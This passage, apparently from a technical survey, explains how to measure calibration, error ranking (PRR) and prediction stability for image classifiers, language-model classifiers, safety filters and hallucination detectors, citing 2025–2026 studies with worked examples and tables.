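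A low flip rate does not make a classifier good. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Their proposed measure, posterior agreement, compares the class probabilities on original and changed inputs without using labels. It detects changes in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same, but because a robust classifier can still be wrong, it also has to be read alongside accuracy.

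### Six mild changes to images

Kalita and Singh's study, published in October 2026, shows what flip tests can add to confidence. Their main experiment used four convolutional networks with fixed, pretrained weights and a final layer trained on each of four datasets. They applied six changes to 1,000 images per run and repeated every combination three times. To check that the changes didn't alter the correct answer, they had a vision-language model classify 360 changed photographs, and it chose the original class every time. The average share of answers that flipped, in percent, was as follows for three of the datasets:

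| Change | CIFAR-10 | Intel-Scene (landscapes and buildings) | OCTMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 10% brighter | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Slight noise | 6.1 | 2.0 | 21.9 |
| 10% more contrast | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Slight blur | 9.1 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| JPEG compression | 21.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The zero for retinal scans is an artefact, because a two-degree rotation left these very small images unchanged. The size of a change was a poor predictor of how many answers it flipped. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images half as much as brightening did, measured by Euclidean distance, but flipped almost eight times as many answers. A flip rate therefore applies only to the classifier and the set of changes tested.

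Flips were a weak sign of error. The share of input changes that left an answer unchanged detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for plain confidence. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, it was no better than chance (0.51). This is expected if flips mostly reflect a small gap, which the original output already shows. Testing the six changes also took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction.

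On the retinal scans, many wrong answers were stable. One network classified only 62.9% of the scans correctly, but its answers stayed the same under 91.3% of the input changes. Even if only wrong answers had flipped, they would have stayed the same under more than three quarters of the changes.

Checking whether a prediction survived small changes to the input did add information when something had distorted the confidence itself. This happened under the adversarial attacks and on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, where the check detected errors better than the logit margin did. The check didn't have this advantage under other kinds of corruption.

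The study also offers a guarantee against a fixed set of changes. An answer can flip only if its logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. One applies the six changes to, say, 1,000 unlabelled images and records √2 times the largest logit movement for each image. For a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new image passes if its logit margin exceeds the threshold, so there is no need to compute its changed versions. The probability that an image passes and its answer then flips under any of the six changes is at most 5%, and this limit held in all 84 runs.

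The guarantee is about all images, including those that don't pass, so if only 10% passed, up to half of those could flip without breaking it. It holds only if new images come from the same source as the 1,000.

### Typing errors in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on French multiple-choice questions. They made a lightly and a heavily edited version of each of 4,200 questions by removing apostrophes or accents, or by introducing typing errors. The heavy version contained all the light version's edits and at least one more. Two other language models and human annotators checked that the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The results come from 3,360 of the questions.

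The heavy edits lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Typing errors lowered it most, by up to 4.0 points. Yu and colleagues also sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by top-two gap. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong, and the share rose with heavier editing.

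The gap therefore helps predict which correct answers ordinary typing errors will overturn. The evidence from adversarial examples doesn't contradict this. On average, accidental changes are less likely to overturn a prediction with a larger gap, but an attacker can choose the change that shifts the probabilities most.

### How wrong the model could be before its answer changes

Robustness quantification keeps the input fixed and measures how far the model's probability distribution could be from the truth before the prediction would change. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a set of distributions around the model's own and enlarge it until it includes one that predicts a different class. The size of the set at that point is the robustness of the prediction. Unlike an uncertainty measure, which estimates how much uncertainty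 there is, robustness measures how much there could be without changing the prediction, so it requires no knowledge of the data the model will be used on.

Their global version mixes the model's distribution P with an arbitrary other one, Q, in the proportions 1 − ε and ε. It needs a generative model, which assigns a probability to every combination of class and input. Let Δ be the lead of the top class in these joint probabilities. The most damaging Q puts all its weight on the runner-up class for this input, which adds ε to the runner-up's probability while the lead shrinks to (1 − ε)Δ. The two are equal at

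$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, multiplied by the probability of the input. An input to which the model assigns very low probability therefore has low robustness even if its gap is large. A local version instead alters the model's individual parameters.

Detavernier and De Bock compared both versions with six uncertainty measures, including confidence and the top-two gap, on 14 small datasets. They scored each measure by the accuracy of the retained answers, averaged over all rejection levels. This average is the classifier's term in the retained-set PRR. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, local robustness was best on six datasets, and no uncertainty measure was best on more than three. With a type of decision forest, local robustness was best on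 seven.

They then trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and corrupted 20% of the feature values, so that the training data differed from the test data. Local robustness was now best on nine of the 14 datasets. The averages over all datasets are less one-sided than these counts. Confidence scored slightly higher than local robustness in the standard setting (0.893 against 0.887), but lower with 50 examples and corrupted values (0.829 against 0.842).

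To see whether the two approaches complement each other, Detavernier and De Bock ranked the predictions by each and took a weighted average of the ranks. With naive Bayes, combining one uncertainty measure with global robustness did better than either alone on eight datasets, and combining it with local robustness did so on four. The improvements were small, mostly below one percentage point. With the forests, the combinations did better than either component on only one or two datasets and often gave one component all the weight. The two approaches therefore contain different information, at least for naive Bayes.

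Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities. They measure the difference between two distributions by how much one distorts the odds of the other, and prove that the robustness of a prediction is then

$$r = \frac{p^{(1)} - p^{(2)}}{p^{(1)}}$$

This is the top-two gap divided by the confidence, so an ordinary file of predictions is enough to compute it. Row 9 has a robustness of 0.27, and row 4, the confident error, has 0.92. Since r equals 1 − p⁽²⁾/p⁽¹⁾, it always ranks predictions in the same order as the logit margin and gives the same PRR. The formula therefore offers a new interpretation but no new way to detect errors.

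Lassance and De Bock also used it to choose, for each input, between the two most accurate of three models. One version of this method beat the model with the best validation accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets, and on 12 when they had corrupted 5% of the training and validation labels. Most gains were less than one percentage point.

### The three metrics on shifted data

Flip counts show which answers changed, but not whether the confidence is still reliable afterwards. For that, one has to recompute ECE, PRR and prediction stability on the changed inputs. Take the darker images from the flip example and suppose that the two highest probabilities in every row stay the same:

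| | Original images | Darker images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ECE (five bins) | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| PRR (all-samples) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Stability, correct predictions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Stability, incorrect predictions | 0.40 | 0.45 |

ECE more than doubles because accuracy falls while confidence doesn't. PRR hardly changes, since the new errors are in rows 7 and 9, which were already near the bottom of the ranking. Although four of the ten answers changed, stability on correct predictions rises slightly because two correct predictions with low stability became incorrect and left that group.

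The results on French text show that mild shifts may leave ECE almost unchanged. It rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model and editing level, but never by more than one percentage point, and these increases could largely be due to chance. Accuracy within a confidence range can still change when ECE is steady. For Qwen3-14B, heavy editing lowered ECE from 6.5% to 6.0%, but accuracy dropped from 51% to 34% among answers with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. Yu and colleagues picked this range as an illustration, so chance may have exaggerated the drop.

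Corrections fitted on the original questions also worked on the edited ones. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on the heavily edited questions from 6.0% to 2.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 16.6% to 3.1% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's uncorrected ECE was almost as high on the original questions (16.4%), so most of its miscalibration did not come from the edits.

A change in class frequencies is harder to correct, because a single temperature can't favour one class over another. In the retinal data that Kalita and Singh used, 47% of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit, but the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. Suppose a classifier calibrated for the training mix gives a scan probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.15 for drusen, and 0.10 and 0.05 for the other two diseases. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old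 one, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives 0.45 for drusen and 0.36 for normal. The prediction should therefore change from normal to drusen, even though the scan is the same and the original gap between the two classes was 0.55.

The seven networks tested on these scans had an ECE between 0.115 and 0.167, compared with at most 0.018 on CIFAR-10. For the four convolutional networks, the average AUROC of confidence was 0.78, which corresponds to a PRR of 0.56, compared with a PRR of 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The shift explains only part of the difference from CIFAR-10, since the scans are also harder to classify. Correcting for the class mix reduced the difference between the networks' accuracy and their consistency under the six changes by about 40%.

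If the new inputs belong to none of the classes, every answer is wrong. ECE then equals mean confidence, PRR is undefined, and prediction stability can be computed only for incorrect predictions. On such data, mean confidence and the mean gap should both be low compared with their values on the ordinary test set.

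## Measuring language models used as classifiers

A language model can classify texts when prompted to choose one label from a list. It answers in text, without giving a probability for each class, but it does compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The analyst has to derive a confidence from these token probabilities or from the text itself. ECE, PRR and prediction stability then depend on how the confidence is derived as well as on the model.

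### Probabilities of the label tokens

Token probabilities come closest to the output of an ordinary classifier. Suppose a model has to call a review "positive", "neutral" or "negative", and gives these words probabilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 at the point where its answer begins. The remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens, such as "The". If q_k is the probability of label k, dividing by the total over the K allowed labels gives

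$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j}$$

The probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives a confidence of 0.60 and a top-two gap of 0.30. These values vary continuously, so ties are rare and ECE has the same binning problems as for any other classifier.

Renormalising can change PRR as well as ECE, because the total probability of the allowed labels differs between inputs. If another review gets 0.45, 0.05 and 0, its highest probability is lower than the first review's 0.54, but after renormalising its confidence is 0.90. When the total is very small, most of the model's probability is on other outputs and the renormalised values mean little, so the total is worth saving with each entry.

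When a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token label with 0.9 at each step gets 0.73, less than a one-token label with 0.80. Averaging the token probabilities would instead rank the three-token label higher. The product is the right value to renormalise because it is the probability that the model writes that label, but renormalising requires the product for every allowed label, not only the one the model wrote.

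Some commercial models don't provide the probabilities. In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) could obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

### A confidence stated in words

Without token probabilities, the simplest option is to ask the model to write a number between 0 and 1 beside its label. Such numbers tend to be round, and a few of them may cover most of the answers. To see the effect, suppose the classifier in the ten-row table could only state 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and chose whichever was nearest to its original confidence:

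| | Original confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, five bins | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| PRR (all-samples), ties counted as half | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| PRR, worst and best order of tied answers | 0.52 | 0.05 to 0.71 |

ECE does not depend on the number of bins as long as no bin holds two different confidence values. It is best to skip the bins and compare each stated confidence with the accuracy of the answers given with it, because round numbers often fall exactly on the edge between two bins, where a tiny rounding error can move a whole group of predictions into the wrong bin.

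PRR is worse affected, because the error in row 4 now has the same confidence as five right answers. Its value depends heavily on how the program treats ties.

The top-two gap cannot be calculated with more than two classes, because the model gives only one number. With three classes, for example, a stated confidence of 0.7 only narrows the gap to between 0.40 and 0.55. The analyst can ask the model for a number for every class, but these numbers may not add up to 1.

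### Agreement among repeated samples

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that give the most common label as the confidence. The input stays the same each time, whereas the flip rates in the previous section come from changing it. This method needs only the model's text output, but five samples take about five times as much compute as one.

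With five samples, the confidence can only be a multiple of 0.2, and chance also distorts it. Suppose a two-class model gives one label a probability of 0.8 on every input and that label is right 80% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. All five samples agree in about a third of cases, which raises the confidence to 1 although accuracy stays at 0.8. In about a quarter of cases the vote is 3 to 2 and the confidence drops to 0.6. Over all possible votes, ECE is 0.09. Taking more samples per input reduces this error, but using a larger test set doesn't.

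Ties are again a problem for PRR, mostly among unanimous answers. If a model repeats a mistake in all five samples, the mistake gets the same share of the vote as a unanimous right answer. The top-two gap can be computed here as the difference between the two largest vote shares, but it also changes in steps of 0.2 or more.

For longer answers, exact agreement is too strict, so researchers measure how similar the samples are. Agarwal and colleagues compute a score that works like a count of different answers. With five samples, it is 1 if all are identical and 5 if no two have anything in common. The score can rank answers for PRR, but it can't be used to calculate ECE because it isn't a probability.

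### Medical-device reports with 1,154 labels

The MADE benchmark compares these sources of confidence on a difficult task. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of incidents with medical devices, together with codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. Agarwal and colleagues use 1,154 of these codes, arranged in three levels from general to specific, and a report has 8.8 codes on average. The training reports date from 2015 to 2023 and the test reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The results below are for a sample of 10,288 test reports. Because the FDA releases new reports every quarter, later users can test a model on reports newer than its training data.

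A report with several labels has no single predicted class, so prediction stability doesn't apply. For PRR, Agarwal and colleagues grade each answer by its Jaccard score, which is the number of labels that are both predicted and correct divided by the number that are predicted, correct or both. They then use the retained-set version of PRR.

The comparison covered more than 20 models in four groups. Models in the first group had an added output layer with one probability per label (discriminative fine-tuning), and those in the second learned to write the labels as text (generative fine-tuning). The other two groups were ordinary instruction-following models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These had no special training and received instructions, the list of labels and ten similar reports in the prompt. For the first group, the uncertainty score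 is the entropy of each label's probability. For the rest, it is the best of five scores based on token probabilities.

| Group | Accuracy (macro F1), median | PRR, median | PRR, range | ECE₊, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Generative fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Prompted, instruction-following | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.68 |
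| Prompted, reasoning | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 0.59 |

For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column shows a variant of ECE, discussed below.

Choosing the best of five scores after seeing the results barely inflated the average PRRs of the last three groups. With token entropy alone, the averages are 0.58, 0.45 and 0.19, almost the same as those of the selected values.

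The low PRR of the reasoning models is the most striking result, and three matched pairs support it. The Qwen3 models exist in both forms, and in each pair the reasoning form was more accurate but had the lower PRR:

| Qwen3 model | Macro F1, instruction-following | Macro F1, reasoning | PRR, instruction-following | PRR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
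| 235B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer, so the tokens of the final labels get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. If so, token probabilities are a poor source of confidence for reasoning models, and agreement among complete samples might work better. The comparison of sources doesn't test this, since it covers only two instruction-following models:

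| Source of the uncertainty score | PRR, Llama-3.1-70B | PRR, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Token entropy × agreement | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stated confidence × agreement | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Stated confidence was no better than a random order, and multiplying the agreement score by it made that score much worse. The extra samples improved on token entropy by only 0.01 and 0.03. However, the models had to write the labels and confidences in one reply, and asking for the confidence in a separate prompt might give better results.

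### What the calibration error on present labels measures

Ordinary ECE is nearly useless for rare labels. On average only 8.8 of the 1,154 labels apply to a report, so a model that gave every label a probability of zero would have a mean per-class ECE of just 0.8%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore restrict the calculation for each label to the reports that really have it. The "accuracy" in every bin is then 1, and the formula reduces to

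$$\mathrm{ECE}_{+} = 1 - \text{mean probability given to the label when it is present}$$

They average this over all labels. The largest Qwen3 reasoning model had the best value, 0.45, and they conclude that even this model is substantially underconfident.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measure, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high ECE₊. Suppose it gives a label a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 reports, and 50 of them have the label. Its calibration is perfect, but ECE₊ is 0.5. In general, a calibrated classifier gets

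$$\mathrm{ECE}_{+} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

which is zero only if its probabilities are all 0 or 1. A classifier that gave every label a probability of 1 on every report would also score zero, although it would be wildly overconfident.

For the models that write their labels, ECE₊ also counts every missing label as a probability of zero. Kimi-K2-Instruct has an ECE₊ of 0.97 and a mean Jaccard score of 0.07, so it must have missed most of the correct labels. ECE₊ is therefore closer to a test of how many correct labels a model finds than of calibration, but it is still informative. For the most accurate fine-tuned model, a discriminative Llama with 8 billion parameters, it rises from 0.32 on the most common labels to 0.86 on the rarest.

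The labels are uncertain too, because nobody has measured how consistently the FDA's coders assign them. Agarwal and colleagues advise against using the dataset to build systems for real reporting.

### Whether different metrics rank the methods alike

Analysts can choose among dozens of uncertainty scores, and which one looks best may depend on the metric. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on three small language models from 2023. The models weren't acting as classifiers, but each response received a label or a grade for quality, so AUROC and PRR apply in the same way.

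In this study, a hallucination is a statement unsupported by the text the model was given or by what it should have learned in training. For one task, people had marked the unsupported passages in answers about supplied documents. The other three tasks used requests for short facts, long descriptions and information about invented things, the last of which the model should decline.

Their PRR is the retained-set version, computed for rejection rates from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. At 100% rejection, where no responses remain, quality is set to 1. The random baseline is the average of 1,000 shuffles. Tied responses stay in input order, which affects the results for scores with few distinct values. For example, the number of different meanings among ten samples can take only ten values, so many of the roughly 2,000 responses are tied.

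Most of the 46 scores are not probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues replace ECE with the rank-calibration error. To compute it, they sort the responses by uncertainty into ten bins with equal numbers of responses, then measure how far the order of the bins differs from the order of their average quality. A score can have zero rank-calibration error even if none of its values match an accuracy.

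For each of the 12 combinations of task and model, they ranked the scores by each metric and correlated the rankings. AUROC and PRR agreed closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. This is expected, because the all-samples version of PRR would have given exactly the same ranking as AUROC on the tasks with right-or-wrong labels. PRR and rank-calibration error agreed less well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.94 when lower error is ranked as better.

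The task made a much bigger difference than the metric. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agnimo and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks with the same model, but was between 0.30 and 0.71 across models on the same task. A score's performance on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another, at least for these older models.

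They also tested response length as a baseline that ignores the model's uncertainty. On the supplied documents, length had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-13B, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Longer responses have more room for an unsupported statement, and the share of that model's responses containing one rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length predicted unsupported statements barely better than chance. Any score that adds up uncertainty over tokens also grows with length, which may explain part of its success. Short class labels largely avoid this problem, but sets of labels like those in MADE may not.

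### Models that classify content as safe or harmful

Some language models work as filters that label a user's request or another model's reply "safe" or "unsafe". With two labels, renormalised token probabilities are easy to obtain. As with any two-class classifier, prediction stability gives no information beyond the mean confidence.

A change in the mix of cases causes more trouble. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, but only 1% are harmful in use. When it labels a message "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.90, correcting for the new mix as in the retinal-scan example gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "unsafe" and 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.198 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of only 0.08 that the message is harmful. An operator who blocks everything above 0.90, believing that nine in ten of these messages are harmful, could be blocking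 mostly harmless ones.

A single ECE would hardly reveal this, because nearly all answers are "safe". If 99% of messages were in fact safe, a filter that labelled every message "safe" with a confidence of 0.99 would have an ECE of zero and block nothing. It is better to report ECE separately for messages labelled "safe" and "unsafe", along with the number of each.

Some users also disguise harmful requests to get them past the filter. In most of the previous section's comparisons, classifiers were more confident on attacked images than on the originals, and the same could happen with disguised text. Disguised requests belong in a separate dataset, because in a pooled test set their effect on each metric depends on how many the tester included.

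The definition of harm also affects calibration. If three out of four annotators would call a message harmful, a confidence of 0.75 is calibrated against the label of one annotator chosen at random but too low against the majority's label.

### When the correctness labels are wrong

Free-text answers are harder to check than class labels, so researchers often measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer or ask another language model to judge it. Both methods can misjudge answers, and Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that the effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are random.

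If each label is flipped at random with probability r, they find that

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2r)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + r$$

When right and wrong answers are equally common, randomly flipping a fraction r of the correctness labels multiplies the all-samples PRR by 1 − 2r. With 10% of the labels flipped, a PRR of 0.85 would drop to 0.68. PRR falls further when errors are rare. If 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, flipping a tenth of all labels leaves 900 true errors marked as wrong and also marks 900 right answers as wrong. Half of the apparent errors are then false, and PRR falls from 0.85 to about 0.41. The PRR of every uncertainty score falls by the same proportion, so the ranking of the scores stays the same.

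Random label flips also make a confident classifier look overconfident. If 5% of labels are flipped, a classifier that reports 0.95 confidence and is right 95% of the time appears to be right only 90.5% of the time, which adds 0.045 to its ECE.

A judge's mistakes are more harmful when they depend on the answer, because they can make one uncertainty score look better than another. A judge model trained similarly to the classifier may accept false answers that the classifier gives with high confidence. If it accepted the false answer in row 4 of the ten-row table, PRR would rise from 0.52 to 0.88, while ECE with five bins would change only from 0.080 to 0.090. If it instead rejected the right answer in row 1, PRR would fall to 0.08. A judge that tends to reject long answers would make any uncertainty score that grows with length look better.

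Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness measure that made each of 14 uncertainty scores look best on question-answering datasets. They counted how often each score ranked among the top three under that measure and under a reference measure, the average over several judges. Perplexity, which averages token uncertainty over the answer, ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time under the reference and 44.4% under its most favorable measure. Even answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. A researcher who chooses the correctness measure after seeing the results can therefore make a mediocre method look competitive.

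Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so they also suggest using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with tests.

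Agnimo and colleagues found their rankings less sensitive. When they replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model of similar size, the new rankings of the uncertainty scores by AUROC had correlations of 0.91 to 0.995 with the old ones. The two studies are compatible, because much of the disagreement Ielanskyi and colleagues found was between judge models and measures of word overlap. But stable rankings don't prove that the labels are right. On Mistral's long descriptions, the two judges agreed on only 72% of the right-or-wrong labels, and nobody had checked the Qwen judge against human judgments.

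Checking a sample of labels by hand can show how often the judge errs and whether its errors depend on confidence. The sample has to be random, or random within each range of confidence. Checking and correcting only the confident answers that the judge marked as wrong, which lower PRR most, would tend to make PRR too high, because it can remove confident errors but not add any.

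## Reading the three metrics together in one report

A two-class classifier whose confidence is always 0.9 and that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero for any choice of bins. Its PRR is also zero, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. Its prediction stability is 0.80 on both correct and incorrect predictions.

This classifier's confidence is as useless for finding errors as that of share-price model A, but someone who saw only its ECE and its stability on correct predictions would think it excellent. Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of total confidence that falls on correct predictions. If the confidence is constant, this share equals the accuracy. In the ten-row table, correct predictions account for 5.80 of the 7.80 units of confidence, a share of 0.74, which is only slightly above the accuracy of 0.70.

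### The ten predictions at temperature 2

Temperature scaling can be applied directly to a file of probabilities. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2 the power is a square root. Row 1 has probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, whose square roots are 0.99, 0.10 and 0.10, so its confidence falls to 0.83. Doing this to all ten rows gives:

| | Original | Temperature 2 |
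|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ECE (five bins) | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| PRR (all-samples) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Stability, correct predictions | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Stability, incorrect predictions | 0.40 | 0.22 |

ECE hardly changes, although the classifier has gone from overconfident to underconfident in every occupied bin. PRR stays the same because the ten rows keep their order. Stability changes a lot. The classifier is no better or worse at separating errors from correct predictions, even though the lower stability on errors looks like an improvement and the lower stability on correct predictions looks like a loss.

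A temperature between 1 and 2 should do better, and at 1.5 the mean confidence is 0.69, almost equal to the accuracy. Yet ECE with five bins rises to 0.106. Row 7 now has a confidence of 0.601, and if it were just below the bin edge at 0.6, ECE would be about 0.07. With so few predictions, ECE depends too much on where the bin edges fall to be useful for choosing a temperature.

### When temperature scaling changes the ranking

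With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. Temperature scaling divides this difference by T for every prediction, so the predictions stay in the same order of confidence and PRR can't change.

With more classes, the confidence at temperature T is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} \big(p_j / p^{(1)}\big)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum covers all classes except the predicted one. Two predictions can swap places because their sums may grow at different rates. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. One prediction has probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the other has 0.512, 0.463 and 0.025. At temperature 3, the first has a confidence of 0.411 and the second 0.428. The tiny third probability of the second prediction grows, but it still takes less from the top class than the two medium-sized rivals of the first prediction do.

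At very low temperatures, confidence ranks predictions by their logit margin, which is the difference between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by the difference between the largest logit and the average logit.

In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE of three networks but left the quality of their rankings largely unchanged. This is better evidence that swaps are rare than the paper's argument that two predictions have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because a pair swaps whenever such a temperature lies between 1 and the one chosen.

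Other corrections can damage the ranking. Histogram binning with five equal-width bins brings ECE on the ten rows to zero but lowers their PRR from 0.52 to 0.38, because it gives rows 1 to 6 one confidence and rows 7 to 10 another. Rabanser and Papernot advise against this kind of binning for a system that abstains.

### How good a calibrated classifier can be

A classifier that makes mistakes usually can't have an ECE of 0, a PRR of 1 and the ideal stability values all at once. According to *Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)*, calibration and discrimination are both perfect only if every predicted probability is 0 or 1 and matches the label.

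Take a perfectly calibrated two-class classifier whose confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. It is right 75% of the time. At confidence p, the gap is 2p − 1, a share p of the answers is right and a share 1 − p is wrong. The expected stability values are therefore

$$S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,(2p-1)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{0.417}{0.75} = 0.56 \qquad S_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)(2p-1)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \frac{0.083}{0.25} = 0.33$$

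A stability of 0.33 on errors is a result of calibration here, not a fault. Some answers with a confidence of 0.9 have to be wrong, because if they were all right, the confidence would be too low.

PRR has a limit for the same reason. If we draw two predictions with confidences p and p′, where p is higher, the chance that only the first is right exceeds the chance that only the second is right by exactly p − p′. Averaging over all pairs gives, for a calibrated classifier with accuracy a,

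$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p - p'|}{2a(1-a)}$$

For the evenly spread classifier, the average difference between two confidences is 1/6, so PRR is 0.167/0.375, or 0.44. At 75% accuracy, the formula depends only on how widely the confidences are spread. The widest possible spread puts half the answers at 0.5 and half at 1, which gives a PRR of 0.67 and a stability of zero on errors. A calibrated two-class classifier with accuracy a can't have a PRR above 2 − 1/a, which is 0.89 at 90% accuracy. The limit is much looser with many classes, because confidence can then go well below 0.5.

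van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated perfectly calibrated risk scores for 100,000 people, 1,000 times for each of six distributions. Scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 had an AUROC of 0.72, which matches a PRR of 0.44 because PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Other distributions over the same range gave AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.79, or PRRs between 0.22 and 0.58. All were equally well calibrated, so a moderate PRR isn't necessarily a sign that someone could improve the confidence by adjusting it.

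Calibration and ranking do not trade off against each other. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, trace the contrary belief to a proof that a perfectly calibrated model can't have an AUROC above 0.83, but the proof assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Their counterexample is a test whose results are normally distributed in healthy people and follow the same distribution, shifted upwards, in patients. The AUROC for telling patients from healthy people is 0.76 if the shift is one standard deviation and 0.98 if it is three. In both cases a suitable S-shaped curve turns the results into perfectly calibrated probabilities without changing anyone's rank. How well the test separates the groups depends on what it measures. Similarly, the evenly spread classifier can't reach a stability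 near zero on errors by rescaling its confidence. It would need different information, such as a better image or a second test, to move the doubtful cases towards 0.5 and the clear ones towards 1.

A useful reference is therefore what the classifier would achieve if its own confidences were calibrated. The simulation used to find the noise in ECE can provide it for the other metrics as well. For large files there is a shortcut, which is to count each prediction as right with weight p and as wrong with weight 1 − p. On the ten rows, this gives:

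| | Observed | If the confidences were calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| PRR (all-samples) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Stability, correct predictions | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Stability, incorrect predictions | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The stability of 0.40 on errors is close to what calibration alone would produce.

### The distance from the oracle and its causes

Rabanser and Papernot studied why real classifiers fall short of the oracle. If a classifier has accuracy a and answers a share c of its inputs, the oracle's accuracy on those answers is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's. In the ten-row table at a coverage of 0.5, the oracle makes no errors and the classifier gets four of five answers right, so the gap is 0.20. The average gap over all coverage levels is the excess AURC, 0.088.

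They name five contributions to the gap:

- ambiguous inputs, on which even the best possible classifier would err;
- a model too simple to match the best possible classifier;
- a confidence that ranks inputs in the wrong order;
- chance, because the test set is finite;
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

Their theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these contributions. It needs a small correction, because the printed formula for the model's limits gives zero for any classifier that always predicts class 1, however often it errs. The theorem holds if we instead measure that contribution as the extra error compared with the best possible classifier. But ambiguity and model limits then add up to the entire error rate among the accepted answers, which is never smaller than the gap. The list is therefore useful for identifying possible causes, but it doesn't show how much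 of the gap each one accounts for.

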